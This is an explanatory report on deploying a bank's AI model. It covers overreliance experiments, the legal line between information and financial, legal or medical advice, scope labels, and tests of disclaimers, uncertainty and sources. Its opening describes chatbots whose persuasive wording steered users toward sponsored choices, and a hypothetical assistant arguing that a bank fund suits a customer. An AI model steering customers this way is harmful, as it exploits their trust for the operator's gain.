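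In every group, most participants preferred a dollar to keeping their book, so many cared little about it. People choosing where to put their savings may be harder to sway. Even so, the gap between 26.8% and 61.2% should interest a bank, because the chatbot showed sponsored books first in both versions and only its words differed. A bank's assistant that lists the bank's fund first and states its charge may influence few customers, but one that argues the fund suits them could influence many more, even with a label on the screen. It wouldn't need to praise the fund much, since the conversations most likely to end in a sponsored choice in the book experiment were those in which the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly.

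### Records of real customers

Evidence from companies' actual customers covers far more people but provides less detail about each decision. The largest experiments, reported in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), randomly gave some users of an online retail platform AI features and left others with the standard service. According to Columbia Business School, these tests covered millions of users and products between September 2023 and June 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% and the share of visitors who bought something by 21.7%. If 100 in every 1,000 visitors bought something without the chatbot, about 122 would with it.

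Shoppers were offered the chatbot at random, so the extra purchases are an effect of offering it. Self-reports of following advice can't establish such an effect. But the extra purchases don't measure overreliance. Some shoppers may have bought the right product because they got an answer about its size, and others may have bought the wrong one because the answer was mistaken. Both purchases count as successes in sales figures. A bank that judged its assistant by how many customers opened a fund would have the same problem.

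Other records show customers turning away from chatbots. Astvansh (2025), in *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents*, obtained 545,987 chats from an American shoe retailer, dated between September 2020 and August 2021, and analysed 478,781 of them. In December 2020, the retailer began using a basic question-and-answer bot that it had bought. Of the 438,712 chats that began with the bot, 22% went on to a human agent.

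Astvansh sorted the messages by subject. Customers wrote about orders, coupons, products, shipping, accounts and payment, but shipping and payment were not among the subjects of the bot's messages. He concludes that customers prefer a person for detailed information, such as shipping, and for sensitive matters, such as payment. The bot also handed over chats it couldn't understand, so a simpler explanation may be that customers ended up with a person because the bot had nothing useful to offer on those subjects. The 78% of chats that stayed with the bot don't show that customers were satisfied either, since they include anyone who gave up and closed the window.

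*Despite rapid rise of AI chatbots in customer service* (McGill University, 2025) reports that customers prefer human agents and trust them more. Transcripts that record a transfer to a human agent don't show how much the customer trusted the assistant or the agent. How customers treated a 2021 bot that could only handle simple questions is also weak evidence of how they treat an assistant that can discuss a delayed payment in detail.

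In a survey by the research firm Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. They may not act as they said, and they may have little choice. For example, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes how customers on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao meet a chatbot before they can reach a person.

### Avoiding the assistant and accepting its answers

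Real customers often seem to want a person instead of a chatbot, while paid participants readily accept what a chatbot tells them. The evidence gives the bank little reason to expect that customers who dislike its assistant will also discount its recommendations.

The customers who avoid a company's assistant may not be the ones who rely on it heavily. Suppose a bank's assistant gives recommendations to 1,200 customers each week. Of these, 960 are comfortable with chatbots and act on the recommendation 65% of the time, while 240 are wary and act on it 40% of the time. Together they act on 720 recommendations, or 60%. If the wary customers all start phoning the bank instead, the number acted on falls to 624, but the share rises to 65%. The bank would see more customers avoiding its assistant and a higher rate of reliance among those who stayed, even though those who stayed act on its recommendations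 as often as before.

Paid participants in experiments couldn't abandon the assistant as customers can. Greubel and colleagues' investors had to send the chatbot a message, and Spatharioti and colleagues' participants had to search at least once before deciding. The experiments may therefore include people who would have phoned their real bank instead of using its chatbot, though people who sign up for online studies are probably more comfortable with software than the average customer.

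Customers may also want different things from a chatbot and a person. Someone who was charged twice for a pair of shoes needs a refund, which a bot that only answers questions can't give. She can ask for a person without doubting anything the bot has told her. A customer asking which of two funds is cheaper needs only an answer, which the assistant gives immediately.

Perhaps the most important difference is how soon people find out that the chatbot has failed them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before answering again. Some assistants always argued for the correct answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to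 follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

The participants in the first of these experiments were students, and answering quiz questions is different from making savings decisions. But the result suggests how one customer could show both habits. If the bank's assistant fails to unblock her card, she knows within a minute and may ask for a person next time. If it understates a fund's charge, she may have no reason to doubt the figure until her annual statement arrives, and even then she may not notice the error.

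The two habits are therefore compatible, but none of these studies followed the same customers through both. The bank can start by recording in its audit whether the customer asked for a person at any point in the conversation. Suppose 10 of the 40 customers it reached had asked for a person, and six of those 10 acted on the assistant's recommendation, compared with 18 of the other 30. Both rates are 60%, which would suggest that customers who ask for a person don't doubt the answers more than others do. With only 10 customers, though, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so the bank would need to combine several months of follow-ups before relying on the comparison.

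## Draw the line between information and advice, and write the scope label

The bank's audit counted any reply that favoured a particular financial step as out of scope, because the label reads "not financial advice". But the label doesn't define advice, and customers and regulators may define it differently from the audit. The bank needs to know how the law defines advice before it chooses its own definition.

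### Investment advice

For a suitably authorised UK firm, such as a bank, the main question is whether it made a personal recommendation. *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*, guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, sets four conditions for a recommendation to count as personal. The firm must make it to someone as an actual or potential investor. It must concern a particular investment, such as whether to buy, sell or hold a fund. The firm must present it as suitable for that person or base it on their circumstances. It must not be issued exclusively to the public.

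The EU test is almost the same. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains it in its *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023), which applies equally to automated tools that deal with clients. MiFID II is the EU's main law on investment services. The EU is amending it, and the European Commission expects the final text by January 2027 (*Call for advice on RIS to ESMA*, 2026).

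When the assistant told the customer with £20,000 in savings about the fund's charge and past returns, it gave her information. It then said that moving half of her long-term money into that fund would make sense. This suggestion named a particular investment and used what she had said about her plans, so it met all four conditions for advice. ESMA makes clear that a suggestion can be advice even if the customer doesn't act on it. This one would also have been advice if the fund was wrong for her.

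A reply can also count as advice without using the word "should". Both regulators give the example of a firm that lists several products and highlights one with the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product". ESMA adds that calling a preselected product "best in class" and listing its awards could amount to a recommendation. Persuasive chatbots use this kind of wording, and in the book experiment the wording affected choices much more than the order of the list did.

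The bank's knowledge of the customer also matters. If she could reasonably expect the bank to take her circumstances into account, the FCA treats a recommendation as based on them, even if the bank ignored them. Using the same point of contact for a similar service makes that expectation more reasonable. If an assistant reads out her balance and then names a fund in the same chat, the bank would find it hard to argue that the two were unconnected.

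A disclaimer may help prevent misunderstanding, but neither regulator treats it as decisive. If a firm tells a customer that a product suits her needs, it is probably giving advice even if it says it isn't. The FCA wants firms to explain prominently and clearly, without legalistic wording, how limited the service is and the risk that the customer ends up with unsuitable investments.

The legal test is narrower than the bank's label in one respect, because it covers only securities, structured deposits and certain other investments. It doesn't cover suggesting that someone switch to an ordinary savings account or telling them which debt to pay first, although the UK regulates debt advice separately. Of the four kinds of recommendation in the bank's audit, only the fund recommendations clearly meet the legal definition.

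The UK line is stricter for an operator without the bank's authorisation, such as a budgeting app. In one of the FCA's worked examples, a website gives funds star ratings for value, based on the firm's own judgement, and shows every visitor the same ratings. These ratings aren't a personal recommendation, but they are likely to be regulated advice if the firm isn't suitably authorised.

"Should I open a stocks and shares ISA?" is a good example of a borderline question. This type of ISA is a tax-free account that can hold many different investments. The UK government treats recommending one in general as guidance, which needs no FCA authorisation. According to the FCA's examples, advising a customer which ISA product to invest in is a personal recommendation, even if the firm considers nothing else in her finances. The assistant could therefore recommend the type of account, but if its next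 sentence links to the bank's only ISA, the customer may well read this as a recommendation of that product.

### Suggestions for groups of customers

Since 6 April 2026, the rules in the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) have allowed UK firms with the right permission to offer "targeted support", which falls between information and individual advice. It consists of suggestions about pensions and investments designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. The FCA estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people.

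The firm defines the groups and prepares the suggestions in advance, then gives each customer the suggestion for her group. It doesn't have to do the usual check that the product suits her personally, but it must label the service as targeted support when it makes a suggestion, according to *UK FCA near-final rules on new targeted support* by the law firm A&O Shearman.

The bank might define a group of customers who hold more than a year's spending in cash and have no expensive debts, and prepare a suggestion for them about investing part of that cash. An assistant could ask questions to check whether a customer belongs to the group. But if it composed a new suggestion from what she said in the chat, that suggestion would be hard to describe as ready-made. The bank would also need the permission and a new label, since "not financial advice" doesn't tell her that the suggestion is meant for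 people in roughly her position.

The status of general-purpose chatbots is less settled. The FCA's published position is that their users don't receive regulated advice, but Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published in July, recommended that the regulator start examining the effect of these chatbots within three to six months, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). A bank can't rely much on the FCA's current position, because it offers its own products to its own customers through its own assistant.

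### Legal and medical questions

In law, no single test separates information from advice. US states generally reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers. Their definitions of it differ but often depend on whether someone applied the law to another person's specific situation. England and Wales reserve only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, so anyone may give general legal advice. The same answer can therefore be lawful in one place and unauthorised practice in another.

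Suppose a tenant asks a housing charity's assistant, "My landlord kept £600 of my deposit for cleaning. Is that allowed?" The assistant can explain what landlords may deduct and how to dispute a deduction. If it reads her contract and the inventory and tells her she is owed £450, it has applied the law to her case. The first answer is safer for the charity, but she'll probably apply the general rule to her £600 herself, so she may rely on it about as much as on the second.

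Whether software counts as a medical device depends first on the product's intended purpose and only then on its answers. In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines that purpose by the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the maker's clinical evaluation. US law similarly relies on "intended use", and advertising and design can both be evidence of it. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. It also excludes some software that supports health professionals' decisions, but that exclusion doesn't cover recommendations made directly to patients.

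A label therefore matters more in medicine than in finance, because there it is part of the evidence of what the product is for. It still has to agree with the rest of that evidence. A "Not for diagnosis" label won't help much if the advertisement promises to identify a rash from a photograph.

A customer might ask a pharmacy's AI assistant a borderline question such as "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The assistant could repeat the leaflet's warning that ibuprofen can interfere with some of these medicines and refer her to the pharmacist. If it asks for her blood pressure readings and tells her that two ibuprofen tablets a day will be fine, it is making a treatment decision for one patient. An operator that designed it to do this would struggle to justify labeling it a source of general information.

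### What an assistant may call itself or offer

Some laws restrict how an assistant can be named and described. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), existing bans on falsely claiming a health care licence also apply to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the protected terms. The bill also prohibits wording that implies a licensed person is providing the care or advice. Both rules cover the system's advertising and how it functions.

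Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a pharmacy that called its assistant "Dr Ada" in 10,000 conversations a week could quickly accumulate violations. The act has no exception for assistants that add a disclaimer, although a clear disclaimer might affect whether a less obvious name implies a human professional.

Illinois restricts the service as well as the title. Its 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, so an accurate description has some legal weight. But it defines therapy by its purpose, which is to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. A university that labels its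 assistant "wellbeing information" and then has it run weekly sessions to treat anxiety probably couldn't use the exemption.

Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI to schedule appointments but not for "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. If a patient tells a clinic's booking assistant that she can't cope until Thursday, even a kind reply could break this rule. The clinic should decide beforehand what the assistant will say and which staff member it will alert.

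### What the model's developer requires

An operator that builds on another company's model must also follow that company's usage policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit offering others an AI tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence, unless there is "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Operators may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. The policies also require human review before a system automates high-stakes actions in areas such as finance, law and medicine.

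Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes the earlier wording, which prohibited the "provision" of such advice. The current version more plainly addresses those who build or offer the tool, but it doesn't define "appropriate involvement". Whether advice needs a licence also depends on local law, so an operator still has to work through the legal tests.

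Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review certain recommendations in finance, law and medicine before they reach anyone who might rely on them. The recipient must also be told that AI helped produce them. In finance, these rules cover personalised recommendations to buy, sell, hold or allocate money among specific investment products, and advice on someone's own taxes. In law, they cover advising a person on their rights or on what to do in a specific matter, and in medicine, diagnosing a person or recommending a treatment. General information that isn't applied to an individual's circumstances is exempt. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

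The bank's audit found 18 fund recommendations in 500 conversations, or about 360 a week. If the bank used Anthropic's model and a reviewer needed five minutes for each, the reviews would take 30 hours a week. The bank could staff that, but a customer in a live chat won't wait for a reviewer to become free, and a disclaimer doesn't replace the review. The bank's practical options are to stop the assistant from recommending funds or to have it draft recommendations for an adviser, who then contacts the customer.

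### By topic, by act or by consequence

The bank now has to choose how to separate what its assistant does from what it doesn't. The simplest way is by topic, for example accounts and cards but not investments. Customers understand topics, and software can fairly easily sort most questions by topic. But one topic can contain both harmless and risky questions. If the bank excludes investments, the assistant can't tell a customer what the fund charges, a fact she needs and the bank has to publish anyway. If the bank includes them, the topic alone gives the assistant no reason to refuse when she asks how much to invest.

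A second way to draw the line is by what the assistant does. The bank could allow it to explain a product or compare two products, but not to recommend one or carry out a transaction. This approach follows the legal distinction most closely and can apply to every topic.

However, it can be hard to separate a comparison from a recommendation. ESMA accepts comparisons between types of investment as information but warns that comparing specific products could result in a recommendation. "Fund A costs £40 a year and fund B costs £55" is a comparison of charges. "Fund A is the better choice for you" is a recommendation, and "fund A is better value" is somewhere between the two. Drawing the line by type of act also doesn't prevent errors, and a customer can lose money because the assistant explained a charge incorrectly.

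The bank could instead set the assistant's scope by how much harm a mistake could do, allowing answers where the customer has little to lose or can easily reverse her decision. The assistant could then suggest an easy-access savings account but not a five-year bond.

The assistant often can't tell from a question how serious the consequences are. "How do I close my old account?" sounds trivial, but the customer's mortgage payment might be due from that account on Friday. Customers couldn't predict which questions the assistant would answer, so this division would make a poor label. It also wouldn't satisfy the regulators, because the definition of a personal recommendation has no minimum amount and covers even a recommendation to put £50 into a fund.

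Anthropic's policy combines all three. It starts from effects on people's health, rights and finances, divides these into areas such as law and insurance, and specifies the acts that count within each. A bank can similarly write the label in terms of acts on named topics, since customers can understand those, and use consequence internally to decide which permitted answers need extra checks. The question about closing an account would stay in scope, but the assistant would check for regular payments before answering.

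### The bank's label, written twice

The bank's first label is "information about your accounts and our products, not financial advice". It names a topic and excludes an act without defining it. A second version could read:

"This assistant explains your accounts and our products, compares their rates and charges, and can suggest which of our savings accounts fits your plans. It won't recommend investments, say how much to invest, advise on debts or move your money. You can book a call with one of our advisers for a recommendation on investments, contact MoneyHelper for free help with debts, or move money yourself in Transfers."

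Here is how six questions fare under each version.

| Customer's question | "Not financial advice" | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| What does your index fund charge? | Covered | Covered |
| Which of your two funds would cost less on £5,000 over five years? | Unclear | Covered, as a comparison of charges |
| Which of your savings accounts should I use for money I need in six months? | Unclear | Covered, as a suggestion about savings |
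| Should I pay off my credit card before I invest? | Unclear | Not covered: MoneyHelper |
| Should I move half my savings into the fund? | Excluded | Not covered: the bank's advisers |
| Can you put £2,000 into the fund for me? | Unclear | Not covered: Transfers |

The first label leaves four of the six requests unclear. A customer could reasonably read her credit card question as a request for information about her own account or as a request for "financial advice". The request to move £2,000 is neither information nor advice. The second label makes clear whether each of the six is in scope and includes where to go for help with those that aren't.

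The scope label doesn't settle every case. If a customer asks, "Which fund do most people my age buy?", the answer is a statistic about the bank's products, which the label seems to allow, but it is also very close to the regulators' example of an implicit recommendation. The bank should have the assistant decline that question and should keep a list of similar cases for the people who review the assistant's answers. When comparing the two funds, the assistant can calculate the cost of each from the amount and period the customer gives, but it should not tell her which to choose.

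The second label is also 67 words long, compared with 10 for the first, and some customers won't read it. If the screen has room for only one sentence, the one about what the assistant won't do is probably the most useful, provided the assistant tells customers where else to go when they ask for one of those things. The FCA's warning about unsuitable investments belongs beside any list of funds, where customers will need it.

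The new label deliberately allows suggestions about savings accounts. In the audit, customers acted each week on about 300 recommendations to switch to another of the bank's accounts. If all of those concerned savings accounts, the new label would bring them into scope and cut out-of-scope reliance from 720 to 420 a week, even though customers would behave no differently. The change is therefore fair only if the bank is ready to take responsibility for those suggestions, which means checking that the assistant uses current rates and asks when the customer will need the money.

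The remaining 420 probably won't fall much unless the assistant's replies change too.

### When the advertising promises more

Customers may see an advertisement for the assistant long before they see its label. DoNotPay sold a subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, its marketing described an "AI lawyer" that could draft "ironclad" demand letters, contracts and small-claims complaints. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay hadn't tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC's final order requires the company to pay $193,000 and stop making deceptive claims about the chatbot's abilities. According to the FTC's summary of the case, the settlement also required DoNotPay to warn people who subscribed between 2021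 and 2023 about the limits of those features, and it bars the company from claiming to substitute for any professional service without evidence.

A company that advertises its product as a lawyer can't correct that claim by adding a disclaimer that the advice may be wrong. One member of the public asked the FTC to make DoNotPay add clear disclaimers that its legal advice might be inaccurate. The FTC declined, replying that the order already prohibited misleading and unsubstantiated claims and that the company would need competent and reliable evidence before making any claim about its legal services.

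The case concerned claims that went beyond the company's evidence, while a bank's advertising might go beyond its scope label, but the conflict is similar for the customer. If the bank describes the assistant in the app store as "your personal investment coach", she has a reason to treat its replies as recommendations for her, and the FCA's test depends partly on whether she was led to think so. She may also rely on the answers more, as people in the pooled advice experiments did when an adviser's description suggested good quality.

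Whoever owns the label should therefore approve every other description of the assistant, including its name, the advertisements, the notifications and the sample questions above the chat box. They should be able to cite the part of the label that allows each promise and a test showing that the assistant can keep it. "Compare our savings rates in seconds" would pass if the rates are current. A button reading "Ask me where to invest" fails because, under the label, that is the one question users should take to an adviser.

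## Write disclaimers that change what users do

Even with a clear label, some of the assistant's answers will be wrong, and others will be right in general but unsuitable for the customer who asked. The bank adds a disclaimer so that customers check those answers before acting on them. The disclaimer works if customers act on fewer wrong answers and still act on the correct ones. Many published tests measure only one of these effects, or only how much people say they trust the assistant.

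### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." on 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the one they had rejected, and could then change their answer. One group, picked at random, saw the warning displayed prominently beside the feedback.

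Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have roughly halved the rate, to about 8%, or doubled it, to about 32%, so the trial doesn't establish the failure claimed in the paper's title.

The medical students also relied little on the advice, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. The average weight of advice was 0.15, half the 0.30 that Kıyak and colleagues cite from earlier research. Medical students have their own views about a diagnosis, whereas a bank customer may have no idea what a fund charges, so a warning could affect her more or less than it affected them. The researchers also wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so a student who followed the advice wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

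In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) separated good advice from bad. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and could answer again. The researchers arranged for about half of the advice to be bad.

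One group saw the advice alone. A second saw the advice followed by the same reminder each time, to verify the information and adapt it because the model might not know their full context. A third saw the advice with the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. These results are for the logic questions and exclude cases where the advice matched the participant's first answer.

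| Form of advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced overreliance, but highlighting and leaving out the answer also seem to have made people follow less of the correct advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between the two columns, from 1.17 to 1.62. Even that result is fragile, because Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for how many they made, so they could expect one or two to look significant by chance.

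With the jars, the reminder didn't significantly improve the ratio. People adopted bad estimates almost in full 21% of the time, down from 32%, but they also adopted good ones less often, 39% of the time instead of 47%. The drop for good estimates could be chance. Leaving out the final figure was more clearly harmful. The share of people who moved at all towards a good estimate fell from 91% to 67%, apparently because some preferred their own guess to finishing the calculation.

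A classroom trial from spring 2024 also supports putting reminders inside the reply. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students in a Canadian database course a tutor built on GPT-4, and 199 completed the assignment. For a randomly chosen group, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check what it had said. On the first question, which the tutor handled badly, students lost an average of 0.10 of a mark out of 1 after using it to revise their answers, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. The average loss was 0.05 with reminders and 0.14 without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

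Students who saw the reminders also wrote slightly longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22. They may have been giving the tutor more detail, which would help, since people in the medical study by Bean and colleagues often left out facts the model needed. In their comments, students asked for guaranteed reliability, or at least easier ways to check the tutor's answers, such as citations to the course material. One wanted an assurance "that any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

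Making people distrust AI in general may not protect them from a particular false claim, as the warning about AI sources described earlier showed. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports that result from two experiments with 1,223 people, using a misleading article written by AI. A simple disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading didn't reduce the article's influence either. According to the Royal Society, which published the study, correcting the article's content did reduce its influence, but only a correction combined with a warning about the source removed it entirely.

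A bank that finds its assistant has been quoting an old savings rate should write to the customers who saw it: "On 3 March our assistant told you this account pays 3.1%. It pays 2.6%." This would help them much more than a stronger general warning.

These trials suggest that a general warning has a small effect at best. The two reminders that seemed to help both appeared inside the reply and told people to check it. The ChatGPT line in the medical trial also told students to check, but the people and tasks differed too, so the reminder's position may not explain the difference.

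### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant can also express doubt in the answer itself. The best-known test of this is *I'm Not Sure, But*, a September 2023 study by Kim, Liao and colleagues that used answers from a search assistant of that time. The 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. Three groups also saw an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Half the answers shown to one of these groups began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and half of those shown to another began with an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers assigned the phrases at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

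People who saw only plain answers agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. In the group that saw doubt expressed in the first person, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%, but people were less willing to use the system again. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

Kim and colleagues then split the results by whether the AI was right. This was an exploratory analysis, so the figures are rougher.

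| Group and type of answer | Participant right when the AI was right | Participant right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, doubtful answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, doubtful answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

About half the time, people still went along with a wrong answer that came with an expression of doubt. First-person doubt improved their accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and reduced it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. Whether it helps overall therefore depends on how many of the doubtful answers are correct. If that share is a, the change in accuracy is

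8.4 × (1 − a) − 3.0 × a,

which is zero when a is about 0.74. If more than 74% of the answers are correct, adding doubt to them does more harm than good. For the impersonal phrases, the same calculation gives about 57%.

Suppose the bank's assistant began 1,000 answers with "I'm not sure, but", and 950 of them were correct. At these rates, customers would make about 4 fewer mistakes with the 50 wrong answers and about 29 more with the correct ones. If the assistant instead expressed doubt about only 100 answers, including all 50 wrong ones, it would prevent about 4 mistakes and cause 1 or 2. The bank shouldn't rely on exact numbers from a medical quiz, and acting on a wrong answer may harm a customer far more than ignoring a correct one. But expressing doubt about every answer becomes a worse idea as assistants become more accurate.

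It is hard to know which answers to pick, because models' own expressions of doubt are a poor guide. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that hedging words don't reliably reflect how certain a model is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also describes a training method that improves the match between the two, but a bank using another company's model may not be able to apply it. Expressions of doubt are more reliable if the bank ties them to something it can establish, such as a fact about the customer that the assistant can't see.

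Displaying a confidence score may do little to change how much users trust a chatbot. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Each group saw the answer with a confidence label, a percentage, a note about sources, other indicators or nothing. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

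People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed lacked this comparison of a risky subject with safer ones. However, the comparison covers only what people thought of the answers, not whether they acted on them.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, and others took it to mean how much of the answer was accurate or came from the source. One assumed that a very confident system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A bank that put "85% confident" beside an answer about savings could therefore discourage some customers from checking it.

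### Sources and explanations

In the same study's survey of 1,000 American AI users, people who checked answers mostly searched elsewhere or looked at the sources, and seldom used confidence information. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an AI answer, which was wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

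| Shown with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both correct and wrong answers. Sources alone made them agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a bank wants from a disclaimer. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

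The sources worked even though people opened at least one in only 22% to 28% of cases. Some participants said that simply having links made an answer more credible, and people who saw them were more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links to poor sources might have made people more confident without protecting them from the AI's mistakes.

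People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted the answer (69.7%) than when it was consistent with it (83.3%). For example, one answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. A bank can't count on its assistant's wrong answers to come with explanations that contradict them.

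When a user asks about a fund's charge, the evidence favours a short answer with a link to the line of the fact sheet that gives the charge, and no paragraph on why the charge is reasonable. The link should also lead to a more authoritative record than the one the assistant used, because that record may contain the same mistake as the answer.

### Naming the likely fault

Unlike links, specific notices name the likely fault. Blanchard and colleagues include one experiment on this, by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people worked with AI on tasks in three domains. Some received short descriptions of the kinds of cases where the AI tended to fail. The descriptions could help people catch its failures and also rely on it more where it was accurate. That is better than a general drop in reliance, but an operator has to know where its assistant fails before writing such a description.

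A small 2021 study, which predates today's chatbots, suggests that it also helps to tell people whom to ask. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, by Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 32 people read scripted questions about medicines to four simulated voice assistants. Every answer could have harmed the patient in the script. One patient with a headache had asthma and took a blood thinner, and the assistant suggested aspirin and similar painkillers. Two of the four assistants added that the information was no substitute for a doctor's medical advice.

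Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 cases with that sentence and in 4 of 64 without it. The situation was imagined, and people may be less diligent with a real headache. Participants said they would follow the assistant's suggestion in 54 of the 128 cases overall.

The disclaimer was the same in every answer, so it was still a general warning. But unlike "AI can make mistakes", it mentioned a doctor, and more people then said they would contact a health professional. The mention of a doctor is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't test a disclaimer without it.

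Bickmore and colleagues also had the assistants repeat each question before answering, sometimes accurately and sometimes garbled. Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases after an accurate repetition and in 21 of 64 after a garbled one. Repeating the question helps users notice when the assistant has misunderstood, but it may reassure them when the assistant has understood the question and still gets the answer wrong. When the bank's assistant compares the cost of two funds, it should include the amount and period it used, so that a customer can see if it worked out the cost on £500 instead of £5,000. She will still need the fact sheet to check the charge itself.

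### The decline of medical disclaimers

AI models have become much less likely to add disclaimers to medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted the answers that included a disclaimer that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

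The fall is measured from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its size is less certain than its direction. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count suggestions to see a doctor as disclaimers. A model that replaced "I am not a doctor" with "ask your pharmacist before taking these together" would therefore have counted as dropping its disclaimer, even though the second sentence is more useful.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026), a newer audit, collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. Only 11% contained a statement that the model wasn't qualified, but 85% recommended consulting a professional. The figure for recommendations may be somewhat high, because a language model did the counting. In a test sample, it found such recommendations in 85% of answers, while human reviewers found them in 74%.

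Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, a subject on which models had long added more disclaimers than on most others, so the 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers are coming back. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both studies tested, Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of mental health answers, while the newer audit found them in 4% to 24%, depending on whether the question came from a clinician, a relative or the patient. The choice and wording of the questions probably explain much of that gap.

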